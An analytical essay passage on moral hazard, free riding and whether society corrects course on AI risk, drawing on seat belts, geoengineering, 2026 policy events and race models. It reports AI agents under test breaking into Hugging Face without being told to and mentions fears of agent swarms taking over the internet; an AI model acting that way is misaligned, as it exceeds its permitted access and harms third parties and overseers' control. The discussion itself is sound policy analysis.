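### Drivers with seat belts

A seat belt makes an accident less dangerous for the driver, who may respond by driving faster. Researchers call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he found signs that American drivers had taken more risks since the government began regulating car safety. A seat belt differs from a rescuer in that nobody else has to act for it to work.

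The 1966 rules required seat belts and other safety devices. Peltzman recalls in a Chicago Booth interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that his research assistant could not find any benefit from them. Accidents had become less harmful but more frequent, and about as many drivers died as before. Robertson's 1977 critique summarizes Peltzman's claim as being that extra deaths among people outside cars cancelled out the lives saved inside them. Peltzman now calls the work "primitive" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He maintains that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the effect.

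Most later estimates of the effect are much smaller. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the safety devices saved far more lives than the riskier driving took. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no sign of offsetting behavior. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reviewed the field and noted that most tests had found some offsetting behavior but relied on aggregate data, which cannot show how individual drivers behave.

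Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists are a cleaner test of whether seat belts make drivers careless. Belts don't protect these people, so their deaths should rise if drivers who wear belts take less care. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, ran this test, including motorcyclists, on data from all fifty American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Greater seat belt use clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no significant effect on deaths outside them.

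Cohen and Einav could also explain some of the earlier results that supported Peltzman. People are more likely to wear a seat belt when the roads are dangerous, so a simple comparison makes belts look as if they cause deaths. Cohen and Einav got the same misleading result until they isolated the changes in belt use that came from new laws.

The finding has held up fairly well. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced it and added data up to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%, and most of the estimates show no rise in deaths outside them. However, when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars usually rose in states that had tightened an existing law. Two of the estimates that used the logarithm of the death rate also showed rises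 after other belt laws, though one was no longer statistically significant once the later years were added. The test would also miss careless driving that endangers only the people in the car. Drivers may well take somewhat less care when belted, but the effect is far too small to cancel the benefit of the laws.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, concludes that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Between 1963 and 1973, safety improvements left the number of driver casualties about the same. Racing drivers differ from commuters because they have more to gain from speed, which may win them a race rather than just get them home a few minutes early.

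The example of the racing drivers also weakens the objection that AI executives will be careful because they would die in a catastrophe too. The drivers were risking their own lives in a decade when the danger was obvious, and they still responded to the added safety by driving faster. But they stopped at roughly the old level of danger, so the fear of death may have limited how much risk they took.

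### The prospect of a climate fix

Climate engineering is closer to Pichai's argument, because the hoped-for rescue would protect everybody and nobody has yet done it on a large scale. It means deliberately trying to cool the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Critics fear that the possibility of such a fix will weaken efforts to cut emissions. The physicist David Keith discussed this worry as a moral hazard in a 2000 review of the field.

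The philosopher Benjamin Hale objects that critics use the term "moral hazard" for several different complaints. Someone who calls climate engineering a moral hazard may be predicting that emissions will fall more slowly, or objecting that polluters would escape a duty to clean up after themselves. An experiment can test the prediction but can't settle who has the duty. These complaints are also easy to confuse in the case of AI, where a developer might keep up its precautions and still be wrong to leave the rest to governments.

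Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz tested the prediction on individuals in 2016. They told some of their more than 650 participants about spraying particles into the stratosphere, then compared how much people were willing to do about their own emissions. Those who had heard about the technology did more than the others, apparently because they saw it as a threat. A rescue that frightens people may not make them complacent, which fits the earlier point that a developer has less reason to relax if the correction would hurt it too.

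This is weak evidence about how the people who control most emissions would behave. The participants were members of the public who had little to gain by doing less. An oil producer or a finance ministry saves a great deal of money by putting off emission cuts, and could use the prospect of a technical fix to justify delay even if that prospect didn't reassure voters. Experiments on the public mostly do not measure this, so they are also a poor guide to how AI developers would behave.

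### Which of this applies to AI developers

None of these studies observed an AI developer, so applying them to one is an argument by analogy, and the analogy is closer for some cases than for others. A large effect seems more likely when a few people make the decision, they profit from the risk, and they have good grounds to expect help. The banks met all three conditions, while commuters met almost none and hardly changed their behaviour. This is a rough pattern from a handful of cases that differ in many other ways. For example, bankers mostly risk other people's money, while drivers risk their own bodies.

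Frontier developers share the first feature. A few executives can decide to shorten a round of safety tests, and there is no larger group of more careful people to offset their mistake, as there is on a motorway.

AI developers also profit from taking risks, which makes them more like Formula One drivers than commuters. Releasing a model a month sooner can bring in customers and investment. It can also help the company build its next model, which was one of Pichai's reasons for staying at the frontier. Being careful can mean giving up some of these gains, so even a modest hope of rescue could lead a company to take less care.

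The third feature is the doubtful one. German banks could see from the previous year how often banks in trouble had received help, but AI developers have no such record for a catastrophe. Still, as in the worked example, a developer's care depends on the rescue it expects, whether or not governments would act in time. A developer that is very confident society would correct course may therefore still take less care.

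## Whether society has corrected course so far

AI developers had a serious alarm in July 2026, which allows a first test of step 2 in Pichai's argument, the claim that humanity will align against the risk if it is high. The test is imperfect because nobody knows how high the underlying risk was, and five months is a short time for governments to act.

### What a correction needs

For alarm to lead to a correction, at least five conditions have to hold. The two precedents mentioned earlier, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the response to climate change, had very different outcomes.

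| What a correction needs | Ozone layer | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| A visible warning | In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica | Slow warming, easy to confuse with ordinary weather |
| Agreement on the cause | Good enough by 1987, though incomplete | Strong among scientists, disputed in politics |
| A body able to act | A treaty with trade penalties, and only a few chemical companies to regulate | Since 2015, a treaty under which each country sets its own target |
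| Enough time | Yes | Less every year |
| Harm that can still be reversed | Yes, over decades | Only partly, because carbon dioxide lingers for centuries |

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer, before it had been fully proven that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in fridges and spray cans, were to blame. Countries have since phased out nearly all of these chemicals. Governments agreed on a first climate treaty in 1992, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since then, though forecasts of future warming have come down somewhat.

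As in the ozone case, only a few companies make the dangerous product. But chemical companies could stop making CFCs and sell other refrigerants. Frontier AI companies have no equally easy substitute, because the capability they sell is also much of what makes their systems dangerous.

### Alarm, July to September

A warning came in mid-July, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills at the time, but *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down after recent safety concerns* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that nobody had told them to break into the company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

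The break-in did little damage. According to The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, Amodei wrote in September that this made the break-in "easy to dismiss", but that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have been catastrophic.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured tests, and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill apparently wouldn't cover the incident that prompted it.

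On 28 July, employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". One of his posts received more than 172 million views, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, estimated the underlying risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

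The executives followed on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) gives the times in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 10 a.m. in New York, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12.30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that "the direction is correct". David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

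OpenAI paused again later that month, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

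These pauses are the best evidence that alarm changed what a developer did as well as what its executives wrote. But they were one company's decisions, and OpenAI could end them whenever it thought its safeguards were good enough. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that by early November the Washington Post had noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing advanced models.

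### How governments answered

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on 14 September Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and that the House had only that week to act before leaving until after the November elections. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". According to Hindustan Times' *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?*, Vice President JD Vance found it suspicious that AI companies were begging for regulation and called it "a bit of a trojan horse".

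Vance's suspicion is an obstacle to correction. The people who know most about the danger also run the companies that would be subject to the new rules, and large companies can afford compliance better than small ones. So the better informed a warning is, the easier it is to accuse its source of self-interest. In the ozone case, by contrast, scientists outside the chemical industry found the hole, so governments did not have to rely on DuPont's account.

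On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies would police themselves. It called for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but was voluntary, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Three days earlier, Trump had said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. The accord might make individual companies more careful, but it didn't commit any of them to slowing down.

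The United States and China have made a little more progress on AI than the climate comparison might suggest. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI, with the next round due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who said this could help because Washington would need some way to assure Beijing that China wasn't under attack if stray AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure. The agreement didn't specify what counts as an incident or who would respond to a report.

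Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said this had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same summit Trump rejected any global regulation that might restrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. A hotline can stop an accident from turning into a war but does little to keep a company from losing control of its own system.

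### The position in December

On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published new proposals for limits on AI development, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) published *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* under the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" They reported "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay, while the models kept getting more powerful.

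This is accurate for the US Congress. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits of AI developers, and might go ahead without the Republican who had introduced it with her. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes the response to Amodei's essay from Greg Casar, a Democrat who wants to ban superintelligent AI outright: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

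But eleven weeks that include a congressional election are a harsh test, and some governments had already passed AI laws. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to report critical incidents and publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards required for different dangerous capabilities. The European Union's AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI in August 2025. The ban is unrelated to extinction risk, but it shows that a legislature can act quickly when it can see who is being hurt.

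All three laws count against the claim that society does nothing. But legislators wrote them before the alarm of 2026, in much calmer times, so they lend little support to Pichai's idea that danger prompts society to correct course. The laws may also be weak. The blogger Zvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the Californian law and keeps a different one that it treats as real.

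Other states have met resistance from the federal government. A Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans passed a state House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The election of 3 November, which gave Democrats both houses of Congress, is the better evidence for a correction. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. However, the question did not separate fear of AI from complaints about data centres. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the result. But he also cites polling in which four in five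 Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want safety rules even if the rules slow development.

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to overcome a filibuster. But the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that to be very hard at the current level of concern. He sees more hope in narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, and in adding AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass.

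By December, AI had had its visible warning, and the harm was still reversible. People disagreed about the cause. Several bodies were able to act, but the one with the most power over American developers had declined to use that power. The remaining condition on the list is time, and Amodei was pessimistic about it. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

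### How a forecast of rescue can defeat itself

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a prediction can change people's behaviour in ways that make it false. One of his examples was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow ever poorer, which encouraged them to organise and so helped to prevent that outcome. A prediction that society will correct course could also make itself false, by reassuring people that they don't need to act.

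Suppose the underlying risk is 20%. If people are alarmed, the chance of a correction is 60%, and the residual risk is 0.20 × 0.40, or 8%. If someone they trust reassures them, the chance of a correction drops to 30%, and the residual risk rises to 14%. If a leader correctly estimated the chance of correction at 60% because the public was alarmed, and then convinced the public of that estimate, the reassurance would halve the chance.

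To find a forecast that survives its own publication, write *a* for the chance of correction that the leader announces and suppose, purely for illustration, that the actual chance is

*c* = 0.6 − 0.5*a*.

| Announced chance of correction | Actual chance | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 30% | 14% |

Only the 40% forecast comes true. The leader who says no help is coming is badly wrong, but leaves people safest. This gives people who warn about AI a motive to exaggerate, and a warning that works will look foolish afterwards. It also means that an accurate forecast of rescue can still do harm.

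The argument depends on reassurance reducing action, which it might not do. People who think catastrophe is inevitable have no reason to demand a law, so some confidence that the problem can be solved may help. There is also no sign that Pichai's optimism influenced Trump or Johnson, who talked about China and hidden motives.

The problem also has a less direct version, in which each side relaxes because it trusts the other. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes policymakers who believe the companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who believe regulation will fix things. It cites Pichai's answer to Fridman as an especially bad example. A year later, the industry was asking for regulation while Johnson was saying that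 industries could "self-regulate."

The White House accord may also have reassured people, since it let the president and the companies say that they had done something. The vote five weeks later suggests that it didn't reassure everyone.

### Sleepwalk bias and warning shots

The philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in *Sleepwalk Bias, Self-Defeating Predictions and Existential Risk* (2016) that forecasters tend to underestimate how much other people will do to prevent a disaster. Past predictions of environmental collapse, and of chaos from the Y2K computer bug, left out much of what people would do to prevent those outcomes. If Schubert is right, many estimates of AI risk are too high because they give too little weight to correction. This is the best general argument for Pichai's optimism, and it doesn't depend on anyone having good character.

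Society's past record is imperfect evidence of whether it corrects course, because people mostly remember the disasters they prevented as false alarms and treat the ones they failed to prevent simply as history. A fair test would have to count both kinds, which is impossible for extinction because no one would survive to count it.

Nate Soares took the other side in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). A warning shot is an accident serious enough to frighten people but small enough to survive. Soares pointed out that the coronavirus pandemic killed millions, yet governments did not ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. He therefore saw little reason to expect a sensible response to an AI accident.

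His example has weakened a little since May 2025, when Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. But the order came five years after the pandemic began, and this research should have been much easier to restrict than AI because few companies make money from it.

The events of 2026 partly support each of them. Schubert would have better predicted what happened in September. An incident in which nobody was hurt led within two months to a public outcry and to four rival companies endorsing a slower pace. If a forecaster in 2022 had put that in a scenario, many readers would have thought it naive.

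Soares would have more accurately predicted how governments responded to the alarm. Congress went into recess, and the president said that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed. The Kill Switch Act, which exempts tests, is the sort of clumsy response Soares had in mind. But he was writing about warning shots in general, and the break-in at Hugging Face was a very small one. A worse accident might lead to better laws, or only to laws passed in greater anger.

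### Correction under way, or alarm without force

All this may be the early part of a correction. Thirteen years passed between the first scientific paper linking CFCs to ozone loss, in 1974, and the Montreal Protocol. The AI industry went from a break-in to a public call for limits in two months, voters then changed the Congress, and more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. Small corrections can also be quick. When Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack modern encryption standards, cryptographers set up an emergency review group, even though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. VandeHei and Allen report the attack as a threat, but the response is also an example of experts who agreed on a problem and had a forum for addressing it.

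The other reading is that people were alarmed but nothing binding came of it. A correction, as defined at the start, has to reduce the risk. An unenforceable accord may not do that, and an election doesn't until the winners pass legislation. OpenAI's pauses, and Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, probably did reduce risk for a while, but these were precautions by individual companies, not action by the whole industry. Even the industry's most detailed plan for slowing down has limits, since Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

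For now the second reading fits the evidence better. Concern grew quickly once the danger looked real, as Pichai predicted, but so far it hasn't aligned everybody as he expected, because the officials who could have turned it into law mostly treated the warnings as a trick or as helping China. A reader who puts the chance of a timely correction at 90% would need to explain what will change those officials' minds, or how Congress will act despite them.

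How much this matters depends on how soon a correction is needed. In September Amodei worried that a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027. The new Congress first meets in January 2027, and Trump can veto its bills until January 2029. Pichai guesses that AI will reach the level of human experts slightly after 2030. If he is right, a correction could begin under the next president and still be in time, but if Amodei's worry is right, it would have to come while Trump can still veto bills.

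## Free riding on the caution of competitors

The AI industry can correct itself even if a president vetoes new laws. A handful of companies control the frontier, and the risk would fall if all of them took more care. But care is expensive, and each company benefits from its competitors' care whether or not it takes any itself. Pichai said in 2023 that nobody can make AI safe alone. That is true, but it gives every developer a reason to wait for the others.

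### Who pays for safety

A public good is something that people can benefit from whether or not they contributed to it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that groups often fail to provide such goods even when every member would gain, because each member hopes the others will contribute. A lower chance of global catastrophe is a public good. If Anthropic stops its models from helping to build a biological weapon, Google's employees are safer too, and Anthropic can't charge them for that benefit.

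Suppose each of five developers can pay 3 units of money for precautions that are worth 2 to every one of the five. A developer that pays alone spends 3 and gets back 2, so it won't pay. If all five pay, each spends 3 and gets back 10, a gain of 7. But a developer that free rides, paying nothing while the other four pay, gains 8.

This example involves free riding but not moral hazard, because nobody in it expects a rescue. Moral hazard concerns how an expected rescue changes the care a firm takes, while free riding concerns who contributes to that care. A company with no competitors could still relax because it expected the government to step in, but it could not free ride on competitors' caution. The remedies also differ, since a believable refusal to rescue anyone would not help the five developers above, who need an arrangement under which each contributes only if the others do.

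The two problems can make each other worse. If the developers also expect governments to avert half of all disasters, the precautions are worth only 1 to each developer, who would then have even less reason to take them.

Some kinds of safety are profitable because customers want a model that follows instructions. Olson thought that groups could also attract contributions by offering contributors private rewards. Amodei claims that recruitment provides one. According to Zvi's account of Amodei's November essay, when new employees chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. The account says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Amodei calls the general strategy a "race to the top". Zvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that its competitors copy that too.

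Olson was more hopeful about small groups, where members notice who isn't contributing and one of them may gain enough from the shared good to provide it alone. He expected the largest member to contribute more than its share while the smaller ones free rode. Frontier AI doesn't fit this very well, because OpenAI paused even though Alphabet is much larger.

### When one firm's effort is enough

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Everyone in a group benefits if at least one person acts, but acting is a burden to whoever does it, and a second volunteer adds nothing. People who hear a cry for help at night are in this position if one phone call will bring the police.

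Write *B* for the benefit to each person, *C* for the cost of acting and *n* for the number of people. Suppose everyone uses the same strategy and waits with probability *q*. For this to be stable, acting and waiting must be equally attractive. Acting yields *B* − *C* for certain. Waiting yields *B* unless the other *n* − 1 people all wait too, so

*B* − *C* = *B*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), which gives *q*^(*n*−1) = *C*/*B*.

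The chance that nobody acts is *q*^*n*, or

(*C*/*B*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If acting costs a quarter of what it brings each person, the results are as follows.

| People who could act | Chance that any one of them acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

Adding people makes the group less reliable, because each person relies on the others to act. The chance that nobody acts stays below 25%, though, because waiting would be too risky if that chance were any higher.

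Some forms of caution at the frontier work like this. One company can warn the government about a new danger, or publish a safety technique that all the others can use. Amodei volunteered in this sense when he called for a slower pace in September, and three competitors endorsed him within nine hours. But Diekmann's formula assumes all the candidates are alike. If one company has a reputation for caution, the others may stop preparing to speak first because they expect that company to do it.

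Slowing down is different. When OpenAI pauses, its competitors' models become no safer, so one volunteer isn't enough.

### When the least careful firm sets the risk

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described the opposite case, which he called a weakest-link public good. He imagined a low-lying circular island where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own plot. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch and floods everyone, so a high wall on one plot is wasted if a neighbour's is low.

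Free riding is hard on an island like that. An owner who skimps on his wall floods his own house, so he has good reason to match the lowest of his neighbours' walls but no reason to build higher. Hirshleifer therefore thought weakest-link goods suffered less from free riding than ordinary public goods. The owners mainly have to agree to build higher together.

Protecting a dangerous model from theft is fairly close to this. If thieves can steal a competitor's equally dangerous model, one company's excellent security does little to protect the world. Accidents are a looser fit, because each company adds a risk of its own. Suppose that five companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that careful work reduces a company's chance to 2%. With no careful companies, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41%. One careful company lowers it to 36%, and five lower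 it to under 10%. So one company's caution reduces the risk, but not by much while the rest stay careless.

Free riding is also more tempting in AI than on the island, because a developer that skips precautions may take its competitors' customers, while an owner who builds a low wall only saves some stone.

### When caution needs company

In an assurance game, each firm wants to be cautious as long as the others are. It is careless only because it fears that its competitors will go ahead while it holds back. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each firm does best by being careless whatever the others do. The two games can differ in just one payoff. These invented figures show what one firm gets.

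| The firm's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Caution, in either game | 4 | 0 |
| Carelessness, in the assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| Carelessness, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In the assurance game, caution does at least as well as carelessness when the firm puts the chance of a cautious rival at two thirds or more. If that chance is *p*, caution yields 4*p* and carelessness yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). In the prisoner's dilemma, even a firm certain that its rival will be cautious does better by being careless, which yields 5.

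Only the second firm is free riding, because its payoff of 5 depends on its rival's precautions. The careless firm in an assurance game would rather take precautions too, but it doubts that its rival will. An outsider may be unable to tell the two firms apart, since both are careless and both say they would slow down if everyone did.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between countries to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", or assurance game, because the race itself would bring a serious risk of war or loss of control, which makes winning worth less than it seems. The same argument applies to companies if their leaders believe it. An executive who thinks that catastrophe is unlikely, or that humanity will prevent it, expects to gain more from going ahead alone. Pichai's optimism could therefore lead anyone who shares it to see the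 race as a prisoner's dilemma instead of an assurance game.

### How to tell which game it is

A company's support for regulation doesn't show which kind of firm it is. In both games the firms prefer shared caution to shared carelessness, so either kind would sign a rule that binds everyone. The useful evidence is what a company does once it has good reason to believe that its competitors are being careful. If it matches their caution, it probably wanted assurance that they would be careful too, but if it speeds up, it was probably looking for a chance to get ahead.

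For the weakest-link game, investigators would need technical evidence of whether an attacker who loses access to one company's model can do the same damage with another's, and of how far a disaster at one company would spread.

There are some signs of an assurance game. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by September spent several weeks working together on a safety framework. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, disclosed the work but gave no details. Altman also said that OpenAI would place outside evaluators in its development teams. But a company gives up little by taking these steps compared with a long pause, and one that planned to free ride could take all of them.

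Competition law makes assurance harder to get. Lawyers have warned that an agreement among the leading laboratories to slow down could count as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei asked the US government to consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, while Lehane thought no exemption was necessary. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller competitor, suggested that the leaders' calls for strict safety could protect their lead by letting them write everyone else's rules, which is the worry behind competition law.

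Probably no single game describes competition among frontier AI developers. Issuing warnings and publishing research resemble the volunteer's dilemma, and securing models against theft resembles the weakest-link game. The pace of development could be an assurance game for one executive and a prisoner's dilemma for another, depending on how much each fears a catastrophe.

### Models of the race

The formal study of this problem goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

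A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and no disaster follows. If a competitor wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much it minds losing. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap *g*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *g*. Its payoff would then be about *s* − *g*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore raise *s* as high as *g*/*e* before the second team gains by overtaking. With a gap of 0.3 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.3, the leader can be perfectly safe.

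When more teams compete, the leader usually has a smaller lead over the next team. More information is also dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. The figures below are the chances of disaster under maximum enmity, with capability drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
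| 5 | 80% | 83% |

A team that knows it is barely ahead cuts corners to keep its lead, while a team that doesn't know where it stands has some reason to be careful, because it may already be ahead.

Real developers know a good deal about how they rank against their competitors. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Google's best available model ranked tenth on a closely watched index of AI performance, and that Meta's chief AI officer had mocked the company with the words "gemini who?" In the race model, this sort of information makes the race more dangerous. The race model does not cover information about how careful competitors are, which could make everyone safer in an assurance game. A policymaker can therefore favour more disclosure of safeguards while worrying about the effect of leaderboards.

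The model also assumes a single race with a single winner. Companies that release a new model every few months meet again and again, and can punish a competitor that cheats. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield took a broader view in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written at OpenAI. They named five factors that make it easier for developers to cooperate on safety:

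- high trust that the others will cooperate
- shared upside, meaning large gains when everyone cooperates
- low exposure, meaning a small loss for a firm that cooperates alone
- low advantage, meaning little to gain from cheating while others cooperate
- shared downside, meaning that everyone suffers if nobody cooperates

All of these except trust correspond to payoffs in the table of the two games. Lowering the advantage of carelessness from 5 to 3 turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game, and high trust then solves it.

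By these measures, the position in 2026 was mixed. The break-in at Hugging Face gave developers a stronger sense of shared downside, but exposure was high, since OpenAI said its pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's argument that international standards could help, partly because they would solve "collective action problems". Standards backed by penalties would reduce both exposure and advantage, but voluntary ones would mostly help with trust.

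### Promises that depend on competitors

Some of this reasoning appears in the developers' safety frameworks. The three best-known have each contained a clause that makes the company's caution depend on what its competitors do.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described the safety of frontier AI as a global public good. It said that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that Google's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This weakest-link argument is reasonable for security against theft. But the condition is very loose when applied to the whole framework, because it doesn't specify how many other developers must act or how similar their safeguards must be.

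OpenAI's clause is more specific. In its explanation of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared in April 2025. OpenAI was still applying the framework when it published *Path to Astra* in September 2026, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that a new version was in preparation.

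The announcement is a valuable safeguard because outsiders can see when OpenAI uses the clause. The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor is weaker than it looks. If four companies had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of a fifth, less careful company. The fifth company would then set the standard for everyone, even for dangers where the other companies' stronger safeguards would have done some good.

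Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised safeguards strong enough to keep the company's own models acceptably safe, whatever other developers did. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen.

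Three commitments in an appendix depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which roughly means AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
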